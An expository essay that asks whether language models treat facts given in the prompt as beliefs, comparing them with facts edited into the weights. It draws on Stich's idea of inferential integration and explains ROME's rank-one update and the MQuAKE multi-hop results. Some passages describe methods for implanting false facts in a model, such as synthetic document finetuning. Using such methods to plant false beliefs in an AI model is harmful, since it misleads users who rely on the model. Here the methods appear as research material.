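# Do language models draw inferences from facts in the prompt as they would from beliefs? A comparison with facts edited into the weights

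## What inferential integration is, and two ways to give a model a fact

A large language model is a program that continues text. What it writes depends on its prompt, which is the text it is given, and on its weights, which are several billion numbers set by training. We can therefore give the model a new fact either by stating it in the prompt or by changing the weights. Either way, the model will often repeat the fact correctly when asked. But it may not draw conclusions from the fact, and the two methods may differ in whether it does.

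Suppose a model learned from text written while Boris Johnson was the UK's prime minister, and is then given the fact that the prime minister is Rishi Sunak. A person who had really taken in that news would stop saying that Carrie Johnson is married to the prime minister, even if nobody brought up marriage. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is a large test of language models built around examples of this kind, and it uses the term "related beliefs" for what should change. The word "beliefs" is convenient but may be wrong, because a model could carry the information that Sunak is prime minister in a form that yields the right name on request but has little effect on its other answers, and there is an old argument in philosophy that information in such a form is not a belief.

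### Beliefs and the states behind them

The philosopher Stephen Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, distinguished beliefs from various psychological states that help cause beliefs but are not beliefs. He called these states subdoxastic (*doxa* is Greek for belief).

His main example is grammar. A speaker of English who hears a garbled sentence knows at once that something is wrong with it, but usually can't name the rule it breaks. Some mechanism in the speaker presumably stores information about the rules and uses it to reach that judgment. The judgment is a belief, but it would be strange to say that the speaker believes the rules. Another example is vision. The psychologist Béla Julesz showed people two copies of a pattern of random dots, one to each eye, with a patch of one copy shifted sideways. They saw the patch in front of the other dots or behind them. Their visual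 systems must have registered the mismatch between the two images, but the viewers had beliefs only about which dots looked nearer.

Stich argues that these states seem not to be beliefs partly because we lack conscious access to them. A cooperative adult who believes something will generally say so when asked, and even one who is paralysed or wants to mislead will find that the question brings the content to mind. Nobody has this kind of access to the rules of their own grammar. Stich allows for the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis by requiring only that the believer would have access if no psychological mechanism were blocking it.

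Access does not always settle whether someone believes something. In experiments by E. H. Hess, men compared two nearly identical photographs of a face, one of which Hess had retouched to enlarge the pupils. They found the retouched face more attractive but could not say why. Some of them might well have noticed the difference if asked about the pupils, so the information was not wholly out of reach. It still sounds wrong to say that they had believed all along that the pupils were larger. Stich explains this with his other mark of belief, inferential integration, which is the more relevant one for language models.

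He calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because, given suitable further beliefs, almost any belief can help lead to almost any other. Most simply, someone who believes p, and comes to believe that if p then q, may well conclude q, whatever q is. Inductive reasoning adds more ways to get from one belief to another. A person's beliefs therefore form one large network, and a state is inferentially integrated if it belongs to that network.

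His grammar example shows what it is like for a state to lie outside. Let r be some rule of English grammar, and suppose a woman has come to believe that if r, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she also believes r, perhaps because she read it in a textbook, she will probably conclude that Chomsky is seriously mistaken, and it makes no difference whether the textbook was right. Now suppose that she has never considered r at all, although her language system stores it and relies on it whenever she listens to speech. She has the conditional, and the information that r is somewhere in her head, and still she draws no conclusion about Chomsky. The stored rule can contribute to beliefs about what people have said and about which sentences sound right, and to very little else. (Stich suspected that speakers do not really store rules in this form. He assumed it to keep the example simple.)

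Integration depends on what can lead to a state as well as what the state can lead to. A person can come to believe that a dot on her left retina is slightly out of line with its partner on the right because an expert tells her so, because she reads it off an instrument, or because she infers it from any belief p and the belief that if p, then the dot is out of line. Most likely no belief can put her visual system into the state that registers the same displacement, which would mean that this state is isolated from her beliefs in this direction too.

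Subdoxastic states can still take part in inference. The philosopher Gilbert Harman had argued that perception involves inference even at the stimulation of the retina, and that retinal stimulations must therefore count as beliefs, since they play the same role in inference as beliefs do. Stich granted the inference but rejected the assumption that only beliefs can stand in inferential relations. On his view, the two kinds of state differ in the range of inferences they can enter into. A single sensible conclusion drawn from a piece of information is therefore weak evidence that a language model believes it, since a grammar rule can also produce one sensible conclusion.

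He was also careful about how much he was asking for. People do not draw every valid inference from what they believe, they draw some invalid ones, and there may be valid inferences that no human mind is able to make. Promiscuity is about potential paths, and a path may go unused. A single missed conclusion therefore shows little, in a person or in a model, and a fair test has to sample many. (Whether human beliefs meet even this relaxed standard is itself a matter of dispute.)

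Later philosophers have kept the idea but argued about its status. In *The Revisability View of Belief*, Helton describes a promiscuous belief as one that is available as a premise in a wide range of inferences. For example, someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge, and that she need not buy more if there is, can decide to skip the shop. Helton treats promiscuity as one possible requirement on belief, but she defends a different requirement, that a believer's psychology must allow the belief to be rationally revised when the contrary evidence is strong enough. She means this to hold for machines as well as people.

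Others doubt that the marks clearly separate beliefs from other states. Skidelsky (2007), in *La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico*, reviews the objections of the philosopher Martin Davies, who pointed out that some beliefs are unconscious and that people reason by rules they cannot state. Davies thought both of Stich's marks depend on a third, that a believer must have the concepts that make up the content of the belief. Skidelsky finds most of Davies's reasons unconvincing and does not think the third mark gives a principled boundary either. That may well be right, but it is a limited problem here. Even without a sharp boundary, some states feed into far more inferences than others, and experiments can measure this in a language model.

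### Promiscuity and holism

Integration covers two ideas that are easily confused. Promiscuity means that a single state can serve as a premise in any reasoning that calls for it. Holism means that changing one belief bears on many others, and that how well supported any belief is depends on the rest.

Jerry Fodor drew a similar distinction in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) when he described how people, and scientists in particular, decide what to believe. He called the process isotropic because any fact a person already accepts might turn out to be relevant to any hypothesis. Botany could constrain astronomy, for example, if somebody found the connection. Isotropy is close to promiscuity, but it concerns which beliefs can bear on a conclusion, rather than which conclusions a belief can help support. Fodor also called the process Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, because it is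 holistic, in that the support for a hypothesis depends on features of the whole body of belief, such as how simple it would be with the hypothesis included.

Fodor contrasted thinking with perception. His summary of the book, *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985), points to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal to someone who has just learned that they are the same length. He concludes that vision runs on a module, a special-purpose system that can draw only on its own database and the current input, and he calls such a system encapsulated. He sees thinking as the opposite, since it depends on combining information from subjects that have little to do with one another.

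In the prime minister example, a model could show promiscuity without holism. It might use the fact about Sunak correctly in any argument that calls for it, but still say that Carrie Johnson is the prime minister's wife because it stores that sentence as a separate item. A model could also look holistic without showing promiscuity. If an engineer listed twenty things that change with the prime minister and installed all twenty, the model would look holistic to anyone who asked about those items, but it might fail on a new conditional about Sunak that wasn't on the list. Published tests mostly check chosen consequences of a change, so they sample holism directly but are evidence of promiscuity only to the extent that those consequences are varied.

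Both ideas assume that beliefs are separate items. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, find this assumption in everyday talk about the mind. They call it propositional modularity, the claim that beliefs are functionally discrete, semantically interpretable and causally active. Discreteness makes it sensible to say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs are semantically interpretable in that each one is the belief that something is so, and people use this content to predict what others will think and do. Suppose Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs, and that either fact would expose the butler's alibi. We ordinarily assume that beliefs are causally active, so that there is a truth about which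 of the two led him to decide that the butler was lying. Ramsey, Stich and Garon warn that propositional modularity has nothing to do with Fodor's modules. It also doesn't guarantee promiscuity, since a state could have all three properties and still lead to only a handful of conclusions.

### Weights and prompts

A list of sentences could easily have these properties, but it is much harder to see how a set of weights could. A neural network consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another, and each connection has a weight that scales the number passing along it. Training by gradient descent runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error, until the outputs are right. To show how this training stores information, Ramsey and colleagues built a tiny network with sixteen input units, four middle units and one output unit, and trained it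 to judge sixteen statements, such as "Dogs have fur", true or false. They then trained a second network on the same sixteen statements and one more. The weights differed throughout the two networks, and nobody could identify a part of the second that held the extra statement.

Some of that scatter may come from training a second network, and a toy with fewer than a hundred weights can't show how a large model stores knowledge. GPT-J, one of the two models that Zhong and colleagues edited, has six billion weights. A model's stored knowledge is what it can answer from its weights alone, with nothing relevant in the prompt. The toy still shows why replacing one item of that knowledge is difficult, since an engineer has to hope that the item is stored in a particular place.

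Critics of such networks objected that anyone can tell Henry the keys are in the refrigerator and he will remember it, whereas a network would need massive retraining to take in one new statement. With today's language models, one sentence in the prompt is enough to change the answers, without any change to the weights. A fact supplied this way is a contextual fact. It lasts only as long as the text containing it is available to the model, while a change to the weights carries over into every later conversation.

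A contextual fact is also discrete, in that anyone can delete its sentence and leave the others alone. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) emphasizes this point in discussing language agents, programs that keep records of their observations and plans in ordinary English for a language model to read. It concludes that these agents have beliefs and desires in a sense that Fodor proposed, on which such states have content and causal powers and work much like sentences in an inner language. For a language agent, the inner language would be English. That seems to describe the form of the records fairly, but it leaves open how widely the model reasons from any one of them, and Stich's test depends on that.

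To compare the two routes, researchers write facts in a standard form called a fact triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson). An edit replaces only the object, so the running example becomes (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson → Rishi Sunak). To find out which object a model currently supplies, researchers write the subject and relation as an unfinished sentence, "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is", and have the model complete it.

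Zhong and colleagues treat a model as a function f from a text to its continuation. Editing takes f and a set of edits and returns a new function, f′. If q is a question about the prime minister's wife and c is a sentence stating the new fact, then changing the weights means comparing f(q) with f′(q), while using the prompt means keeping f and comparing f(q) with f(c + q).

Fine-tuning and weight editing are both ways of getting from f to f′. Fine-tuning continues the training on new text, such as sentences in which Sunak is prime minister, and gradient descent changes whichever weights make that text more likely. A weight edit is a smaller, calculated change to chosen weights, meant to replace one fact and leave everything else alone. ROME, for instance, looks for the layer that stores the fact and alters the weights there, and its successor MEMIT spreads many edits over several layers.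 Zhong and colleagues count fine-tuning among the editing methods, but their version changes only one layer and limits how far the weights may move. The distinction still matters, because when a calculated edit fails to spread to related facts, the problem may be the calculation rather than the use of weights to store facts.

In-context editing gives the model a fact through the prompt. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, put "Imagine that" before the new fact and then asked their question. They chose this wording because an invented fact can contradict what the model has stored. The wording complicates the comparison with weight edits, because a person can imagine that Sunak is prime minister without believing it, and a weight edit doesn't tell the model to imagine anything.

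Real facts seldom come as triples, and some recent work gives them to the model as ordinary prose. *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) edits a model to make the football manager Fernando Santos a citizen of the United Kingdom, using a short biography that invents a spell at a London football academy to explain his naturalization. The biography gives the model more to connect the fact to than a triple does. The paper then tests the model in the usual two ways, with questions about the individual facts and questions that can only be answered by combining them.

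### Recall, consequence and reversal

The question "Who is married to the British prime minister?" takes two facts to answer. Before the edit, they are (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson) and (Boris Johnson, spouse, Carrie Johnson). These facts form a chain because the object of the first triple is the subject of the second. Each fact in a chain is one hop, so this is a two-hop question, and any question that needs two or more hops is a multi-hop question. Johnson is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but isn't named in the question. The edit replaces Johnson with Sunak in the first fact, so the second fact becomes (Rishi Sunak, spouse, Akshata Murty), and the answer changes even though the model was given no new information about a marriage.

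Here is the same edit with several questions someone might ask the model. The last row adapts Stich's Chomsky example.

| Question | What it tests | Right answer before | Right answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom? | Recall | Boris Johnson | Rishi Sunak |
| Who heads the British government? | Recall in other words | Boris Johnson | Rishi Sunak |
| Who is married to the British prime minister? | A consequence, with the edited fact as the first hop | Carrie Johnson | Akshata Murty |
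| Who heads the government of the country where Stonehenge stands? | A consequence, with the edited fact as the second hop | Boris Johnson | Rishi Sunak |
| Which country's government does Rishi Sunak head? | A reversal | None | The United Kingdom |
| Who is married to Boris Johnson? | Whether unrelated facts survived | Carrie Johnson | Carrie Johnson |
| If the prime minister is Sunak, the meeting is in room 4; if it is Johnson, room 9. Which room? | Use as a premise in an arbitrary inference | Room 9 | Room 4 |

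Recall questions come closest to testing Stich's access condition, or at least the part of it that a text program can display, which is reporting the fact when asked. They don't show whether the model is conscious of the fact. The consequence questions and the one about the meeting room test for integration. In people, access and integration go together as marks of belief. Stich suspected that this was no accident, but he had no explanation for it. A model that named Sunak as prime minister every time but still said the prime minister's wife was Carrie Johnson would pass the recall test and fail the integration test.

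Older tests of editing measured little beyond recall. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) reprints items from one of them, CounterFact, in which the edit changes where the composer Leonardo Balada worked from Pittsburgh to Paris. One item puts an irrelevant sentence about an army camp before "Leonardo Balada worked in" and checks that the model still says Paris. Another asks where the physicist Carlo Rovelli was employed, and the answer should remain Pittsburgh. A model could pass both if it had firmly learned just one association.

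Unlike the other consequences, the reversal requires only the fact the model has just received. It states the same relation starting from the object, so "the United Kingdom's head of government is Rishi Sunak" becomes "Rishi Sunak heads the government of the United Kingdom". Identifying the new prime minister's wife requires a second fact about Sunak. If the model fails at the reversal, the reason can't be that it doesn't know some other fact. Cohen and colleagues include such cases among their checks of logical consistency. For example, if one person is another's sibling, then the second is also the first's.

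Cohen and colleagues call everything that ought to change along with an edit its ripple effect. Formally, this is the set of triples that a model would have to add, alter or delete to match the world after the edit, and the size of the set is the edit's severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France would be a severe edit, since it also changes the country of the Colosseum, the language that people in Rome speak and much else. Giving the musician Prince an extra sibling would change much less. Severity comes close to measuring holism, although no benchmark checks the whole set. Cohen and colleagues look only at facts within two hops of the edit.

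The prime minister example comes from a real change. Zhong and colleagues compared copies of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from April 2021 and April 2023, so their edit goes from Johnson to Sunak and misses Liz Truss's seven weeks in office. Most of their test items are invented, such as one in which James Watt created the film *WALL-E* and the University of Glasgow has its headquarters in Beijing. Invented facts are useful because the model cannot have learned them in training. True facts go out of date, and *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) asks the same two-hop question with Keir Starmer as the prime minister and Victoria Starmer as the answer. In one of its set-ups, the prompt gives each hop as a smaller question with its answer, and the model only has to combine the two.

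A fair comparison between the two routes depends on which questions are asked, because when the fact is in the prompt, several of the right answers are too. "Rishi Sunak" answers the recall questions and the one about Stonehenge, and "the United Kingdom" answers the reversal, so a model could get all of these right by copying. The question about the prime minister's wife is harder to pass by copying, because Akshata Murty's name isn't in the prompt, but a model might still take a shortcut by naming the spouse of the only person the prompt mentions.

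The tests also have to check that the model knows the other facts in the chain. Cohen and colleagues score only edits that the model can recall afterwards, and only follow-up questions for which it already knew the underlying facts. Zhong and colleagues discard any chain containing an unedited fact that GPT-J could not produce by itself. Without such a filter, a wrong answer about the prime minister's wife might mean only that the model had never heard of Akshata Murty.

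## Four views on which facts a model uses as beliefs

Most people who study how models use new facts are engineers who want updates that work, and by "belief" they often mean little more than what a model will say. But their results suggest different answers about which facts, if any, do for a model what beliefs do for a person. Four answers seem worth taking seriously: the context view, the weights view, the format view and the sceptical view. The premises for these views come largely from published work, though the conclusions about belief are mostly a philosophical reconstruction, which the researchers have not defended and might reject.

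### The context view

According to the context view, facts in the prompt most resemble beliefs. Three comparisons support this view. Cohen and colleagues concluded that weight edits mostly make surface changes that don't carry over to related facts, and that their "Imagine that" prompts did better overall. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave a model the same invented facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and found that it generally reversed and combined them more flexibly from the prompt. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, had models answer from facts learned in their original training, without first writing out their reasoning. The models chained these facts much less well than facts in the prompt.

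None of these papers offers a thesis about belief. With Stich's criterion added, they support the following argument:

1. A state is belief-like to the extent that it can combine with a believer's other information to produce new conclusions.
2. A fact in the prompt combines readily with other facts, including stored ones.
3. A fact that an edit or fine-tuning has put into the weights changes little beyond the answers closest to it.
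4. So contextual facts are the belief-like ones, and edited facts are more like Stich's grammar rules, which do one narrow job well.

The stored facts in *ImplicitHop* came from ordinary training, which makes the argument more radical. If they also combine poorly, then much of what a model knows falls short of belief, perhaps including that Paris is the capital of France. A defender could accept this, but it is easier to say that facts can be more or less belief-like and that facts in the prompt are more so than stored ones, especially since Detkov and colleagues found that models also lost track of long chains in the prompt.

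On one view, the prompt can hold beliefs even though the model keeps none of its text after the conversation, because the beliefs belong to a character the model plays rather than to the network. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that it is plausible to credit such characters with minds of their own. In their account, a character emerges from the exchange between user and model, and its mental states are "recorded in the conversation context". They are answering the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks that a textual record isn't enough to unite many separate processing steps, which may run in different data centres, into one continuing mind.

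Keeling and Street rely on Daniel Dennett's theory that a thing has beliefs if ascribing beliefs to it predicts its behaviour more efficiently than a lower-level description would. They leave open whether the theory is true, and they don't specifically discuss facts in prompts. The theory only partly supports the context view, because it allows facts in the context to count as beliefs but doesn't exclude knowledge stored in the weights. For example, a character who says that Paris is the capital of France usually does so because of the weights, and ascribing that belief to the character still predicts its behaviour well.

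### The weights view

Suppositions combine with other information as freely as beliefs do. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, lists supposition as an attitude separate from belief. Someone can suppose that it is raining, work out that the match would then be off, and conclude that if it is raining the match is off, without believing that it is raining. If a model merely supposes what its prompt contains, the evidence for the context view shows only that models are good at reasoning from suppositions.

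*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures what it calls belief depth, which has three parts. Generality means the model uses the fact in tasks only indirectly related to it. Robustness means the model keeps to the fact when it examines its own answer or when someone argues against it. The third part is that the fact is represented inside the network like something learned in ordinary training. Prompted facts did well on generality, but models tended to abandon them when challenged. Weight edits made with AlphaEdit did badly throughout. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model on many generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true, did best.

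Slocum and colleagues do speak of genuine belief, and they say that a prompted model lacks it. They do not say that belief lies in the weights as such, and their own results for AlphaEdit, which changes weights, would count against so simple a claim. The strongest version therefore has to mention training:

1. To believe something is to take it to be how things are, and not only to reason from it.
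2. A believer therefore keeps to it when someone merely expresses doubt, and relies on it without needing a reminder.
3. A model reasons from a contrary fact in its prompt but readily gives it up, and still has its stored knowledge to go back to.
4. Facts that broad training has put into the weights persist through challenges and from one conversation to the next.
5. So a model follows or supposes contextual facts, and its beliefs lie in what training has put into its weights.

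Chalmers gives a reason to expect this. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even when they are asleep. He calls such standing attitudes dispositional, and says that a neural network would encode them in its weights. Attitudes that are active at a given moment, which he calls occurrent, would be in its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. But a contextual fact in the activations could still be a judgment rather than a supposition, because an active judgment that something is true is also occurrent.

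Two later papers give the weights view better support, though each also makes trouble for it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through an aether. Prompting changed what the models said but did little to their internal representation of what is true. The same was true of fine-tuning on answers written in character, so getting something into the weights isn't enough. (Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for their measurements and do not claim that models literally have any.)

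Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that when an ordinary model goes along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always names the prompt as the source. They then trained a model to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. This partly worked, though the model held such facts less firmly under pressure than models trained by SDF on the same kind of fact. The training put a general tendency to trust that part of the prompt into the weights, but each fact is still only in the prompt. A defender of the weights view might say that the training created something close to belief, but would then have to accept that a model can believe a fact that isn't in its weights.

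Treating robustness as a mark of belief also raises a problem, because a state that nothing could change would fail Helton's requirement that beliefs be open to rational revision. Defenders of the weights view need to distinguish change in response to good evidence from change in response to pressure.

### The format view

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, attributes the failures of fine-tuning to where in the network the new fact is represented, rather than to its being stored in the weights. A network processes text in a series of layers, and Shi argues that the second hop of a question such as "Who is married to the British prime minister?", from the prime minister to the spouse, takes its input from the middle layers. Fine-tuning on sentences about Sunak trains the model to produce "Sunak" at the end of the process, but may leave the middle layers representing Johnson.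 The model can then name Sunak when asked who the prime minister is, and still answer "Carrie Johnson" when asked who is married to the prime minister.

Shi argues that the model's reasoning is intact and that the edit writes the fact incorrectly. The main evidence is that replacing the faulty middle-layer state with the model's own representation of the new person or country largely restores the second hop. Shi concludes that whatever writes a fact into a model must produce the representation that later computation reads, and calls this the read–write contract.

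Shi makes no claim about belief, and is concerned with facts in the weights. A general view about belief would go like this:

1. A fact is belief-like if the rest of the model's reasoning can take it as an input.
2. Whether it can depends on the form in which the fact reaches the layers that do the reasoning.
3. Both the prompt and the weights can supply a fact in a usable form, and both can fail to.
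4. So it makes no difference in itself where a fact is. It is belief-like wherever later computation can read it.

This would also explain how information can be isolated in Stich's sense while being stored in the same network as everything else. A sentence in the prompt would usually work because the model reads the new name and so represents the new person in the ordinary way. This explanation seems plausible, but it is complicated by Shi's finding that training the weights to imitate the model's internal state when the new fact was in its prompt worked no better than plain fine-tuning.

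People who accept the format view can also disagree about which form is right. Lampinen and colleagues had a model draw inferences from facts in its prompt, then added those inferences to the training text. The fine-tuned model became much better at reversals and syllogisms, often better than the same model with the facts in its prompt. They suggest that the training text already contained the information and that spelling it out made it easier for the model to use. Shi tested other kinds of reasoning examples as training data and argues that they mostly teach a model more answers to say. If Shi is right about such data in general, adding inferences to the training text amounts to installing a list of consequences one by one.

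### The sceptical view

There are two quite different reasons for thinking that the question assumes too much. The first is that models may have no beliefs to edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, raise several doubts of this kind. A model trained on the writing of many authors may be a simulator of believers and not a believer itself, in which case an edit doesn't specify whose beliefs it is supposed to change. Or a model may be more like a database, where contradictory entries are the fault of whoever compiled it. Even if a model does have beliefs, a few steps of training towards a new output look like more practice at predicting text, and it isn't clear why they should set off any process of rational revision. The argument is then:

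1. An edit can succeed or fail as a change of belief only if the model has beliefs and some way to revise them.
2. Present models may lack one or both.
3. So when an edit doesn't spread, that may not be a failure of belief, and there may be no answer to which facts are the beliefs.

Hase and colleagues present these as open problems and do not deny that models have beliefs. They point out that training on human feedback rewards a model to some extent for being truthful and consistent, which might give it beliefs of its own. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) adds some evidence that models have beliefs. It found that ascribing beliefs to highly capable models predicts their behaviour well, though it worked less well for early models. The paper grants that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that these are beliefs. The simulator idea also leaves room for beliefs.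 One version that Hase and colleagues discuss attributes them to the individual agents that a model simulates in a given context, which is close to what Keeling and Street say about characters.

The other reason comes from philosophers who think that belief is fragmented. They hold that a person has several bodies of belief, each fairly coherent, and that different situations call on different ones. A woman who followed the news of Sunak's appointment might still say "Carrie" when a quiz asks for the first name of the prime minister's wife. We would say that she hadn't put two and two together, and nobody would conclude that she never believed the news. Applied to models, which is again a reconstruction, the argument is short:

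1. If a belief had to combine with everything relevant to it, people would have hardly any beliefs.
2. People have a great many.
3. So belief requires less integration than that, and an edited fact that misses some of its consequences could still be a belief.

Fragmentation goes further than Stich's allowance for undrawn inferences, because in some situations the information may not be available to reason from at all.

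Hase and colleagues have two reasons of their own for not demanding full coherence. First, a sensible person who notices something puzzling thinks about it for a while and then stops, because tracing every consequence would take more effort than it is worth. Second, many changes have no definite consequences. If the prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be several places he might live and little reason to prefer one, so it would be hard to mark a model's answer wrong.

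The sceptical argument that a model may not be a believer suggests that it has fewer beliefs than researchers who edit models assume, while the sceptical argument from fragmentation suggests that it could have more than the tests detect.

### Where the views part

The views differ on seven points. The table gives the answer that a defender of each would need.

| Point | Context view | Weights view | Format view | Sceptical view |
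|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do changes to the weights spread to related facts? | Hardly | Yes, after broad enough training | Yes, if the form is right | Patchy spread settles nothing |
| Do contextual facts spread further? | Yes | They may, since suppositions do too | Often, but better writing would close the gap | They may, without being beliefs |
| Does reversal separate the two? | Yes: it works from the prompt and fails from the weights | It need not | Only until someone writes the fact in a better form | Perhaps, but one missed inference doesn't rule out belief |
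| Is the cause the place or the form? | The place | The training, which usually leaves its results in the weights | The form | Possibly neither, if there is no belief to revise |
| What happens when the prompt contradicts stored knowledge? | The contextual fact prevails, along with its consequences | The model goes along, then reverts under challenge | Whichever fact later computation can read prevails | It varies with the situation or the character |
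| Does use amount to belief? | Yes, if it is wide enough | No | Yes, if it is wide enough | Not if the model has no beliefs; if belief is fragmented, limited use may do |
| What standard applies? | Breadth of inference | Breadth, robustness and likeness to ordinary knowledge | Breadth of inference | None until models are shown to be believers, or else the human one |

The context view is the most open to refutation. It implies that weight changes spread poorly no matter how they are made, so a single method of changing the weights that reliably made new facts combine as well as prompted ones would refute it. It could still describe the methods that exist today, but so could the format view.

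Counting correct inferences can't decide between the context view and the weights view, because defenders of either can expect models to reason well from their prompts. Other evidence is needed, such as how a model responds when someone objects. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) suggests also testing how much new evidence changes a model's estimate. It compared models that had seen a series of outcomes with models that had read a summary of the same outcomes. Even when both started from the same estimate, the same further observations often changed their estimates by different amounts. Two facts that a model now uses in the same way might therefore still differ as beliefs.

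No experiment can settle how much integration belief requires, but the choice of standard affects which facts qualify. If belief required unlimited integration, neither contextual nor stored facts would qualify, since Detkov and colleagues found that models fail at long chains of inference with both. Under a very low standard, nearly every fact that a model can repeat and occasionally use would count. The context view and the weights view disagree about which facts are beliefs only if the right standard is somewhere in between.

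## Whether a fact edited into the weights reaches its consequences

The context view relies on the claim that a fact edited into the weights changes little beyond the answers closest to it. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is a good method to examine first because it makes its whole change with one formula. We can use that formula to work out which questions an edit could affect before looking at any test scores.

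### How ROME changes a fact

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state. In each layer, attention updates each token's hidden state with information from earlier tokens, and then a small feed-forward network updates each hidden state separately.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed ROME after looking for where a model retrieves a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They added random noise to the model's representation of the subject's name, then restored one hidden state at a time to its original value. In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights), the noise cut the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single middle-layer hidden state at the last token of the name brought back 8.7 points. The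 feed-forward networks contributed far more to this recovery than attention did. Meng and colleagues proposed that these networks retrieve what the model knows about a subject when it processes the last token of the name.

They treat a feed-forward network as a lookup table. Its first half turns the hidden state into a vector k, called the key. Its second half multiplies the key by a matrix of weights W, and the result is the value, which the model adds to the hidden state. The key roughly identifies the subject, and the value carries what the model recalls about it. To install the fact that the UK's prime minister is Rishi Sunak, ROME would go through three steps:

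1. It finds the key for the subject, written k*. It runs the model on "the United Kingdom" with various short random texts in front, records the key at the last token of the name each time, and takes the average.
2. It finds a value, written v*, that produces the new object. Leaving the weights alone, it searches for a vector that makes the model complete "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is" with "Rishi Sunak" when that vector replaces the network's output at the same token. The search also penalizes changes to how the model completes "The United Kingdom is a", so that the UK remains a country.
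3. It replaces W with a new matrix W′ that turns k* into v* and disturbs the rest of the table as little as possible.

The third step is a standard least-squares problem. Let the columns of K be the keys already in the table and the columns of V their values, and suppose that W is the matrix that best fits WK to V. Then WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ. ROME wants the best fit that also satisfies W′k* = v*. Adding this constraint, with a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers, gives W′C = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, and since C is symmetric,

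W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The change to W is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, which is what "rank-one" means. To check that it does its job, multiply by k*:

W′k* = Wk* + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*.

The middle step works because (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* is the number that Λ divides by. For any other key k, the same multiplication gives

W′k = Wk + s(v* − Wk*), with s = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

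The edit shifts the output for every key by the difference between the new value and the old one, multiplied by a number s that depends on how similar the key is to k*.

Suppose keys have only two components, C is the identity matrix, and k* = (1, 0). Then s is the first component of the other key. The key (0.6, 0.8), which is as long as k* but points in a somewhat different direction, receives 0.6 of the change, and the key (0, 1) receives none.

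For a real model, Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text, so it is not the identity. It steers the edit away from directions that many stored keys share. For example, if C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, k* = (0.6, 0.8) and the other key is (1, 0), then the other key receives about 0.1 of the change, compared with 0.6 if C were the identity.

So an edit reaches a question only if the question produces a similar key at the edited layer. This is a matter of how the model represents the words it has read, and the formula has no term for what the new fact implies. "Who heads the government of the country where Stonehenge stands?" doesn't mention the United Kingdom. The edit can help with it only if the model works out which country that is, and represents it in much the same way, before the text passes through the edited layer. (A similar key isn't always enough, since the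 later layers still have to turn a partial change into a different answer.)

Two later methods build on ROME. MEMIT uses several layers, which lets it insert thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit removes the part of an update that would change the output for a sample of keys the editor wants to preserve. Neither method adds a step for inferring what follows from the new fact.

ROME did very well on Meng and colleagues' tests. After an edit, GPT-J gave the new object a higher probability than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the prompt. In one example, they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL. The model then wrote that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine, while it described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, as it had before the edit. The edited fact did spread to its consequences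 to some extent, but every prompt about Curie contained his name and so produced roughly the right key.

### MQuAKE and MeLLo

MQuAKE removed that advantage by asking about edited facts indirectly. Zhong and colleagues built chains of two, three or four facts from Wikidata, changed at least one fact in each chain, and had GPT-3.5 write three versions of a question about the end of the chain. A model passes if it answers any version correctly. They kept only chains whose unedited facts GPT-J knew, so ignorance of those facts is an unlikely reason for a wrong answer.

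The results, from 2023, are still the best-known evidence that weight edits don't spread to a fact's consequences. In the corrected figures that Zhong and colleagues later issued, GPT-J recalled 88.3% of the facts that ROME had edited but answered only 7.4% of the multi-hop questions. Before editing, it had answered 40.5% of the same questions, scored against the original answers. Because it could recall every fact involved, that baseline shows it was already poor at chaining facts, but editing cut its accuracy by about four-fifths.

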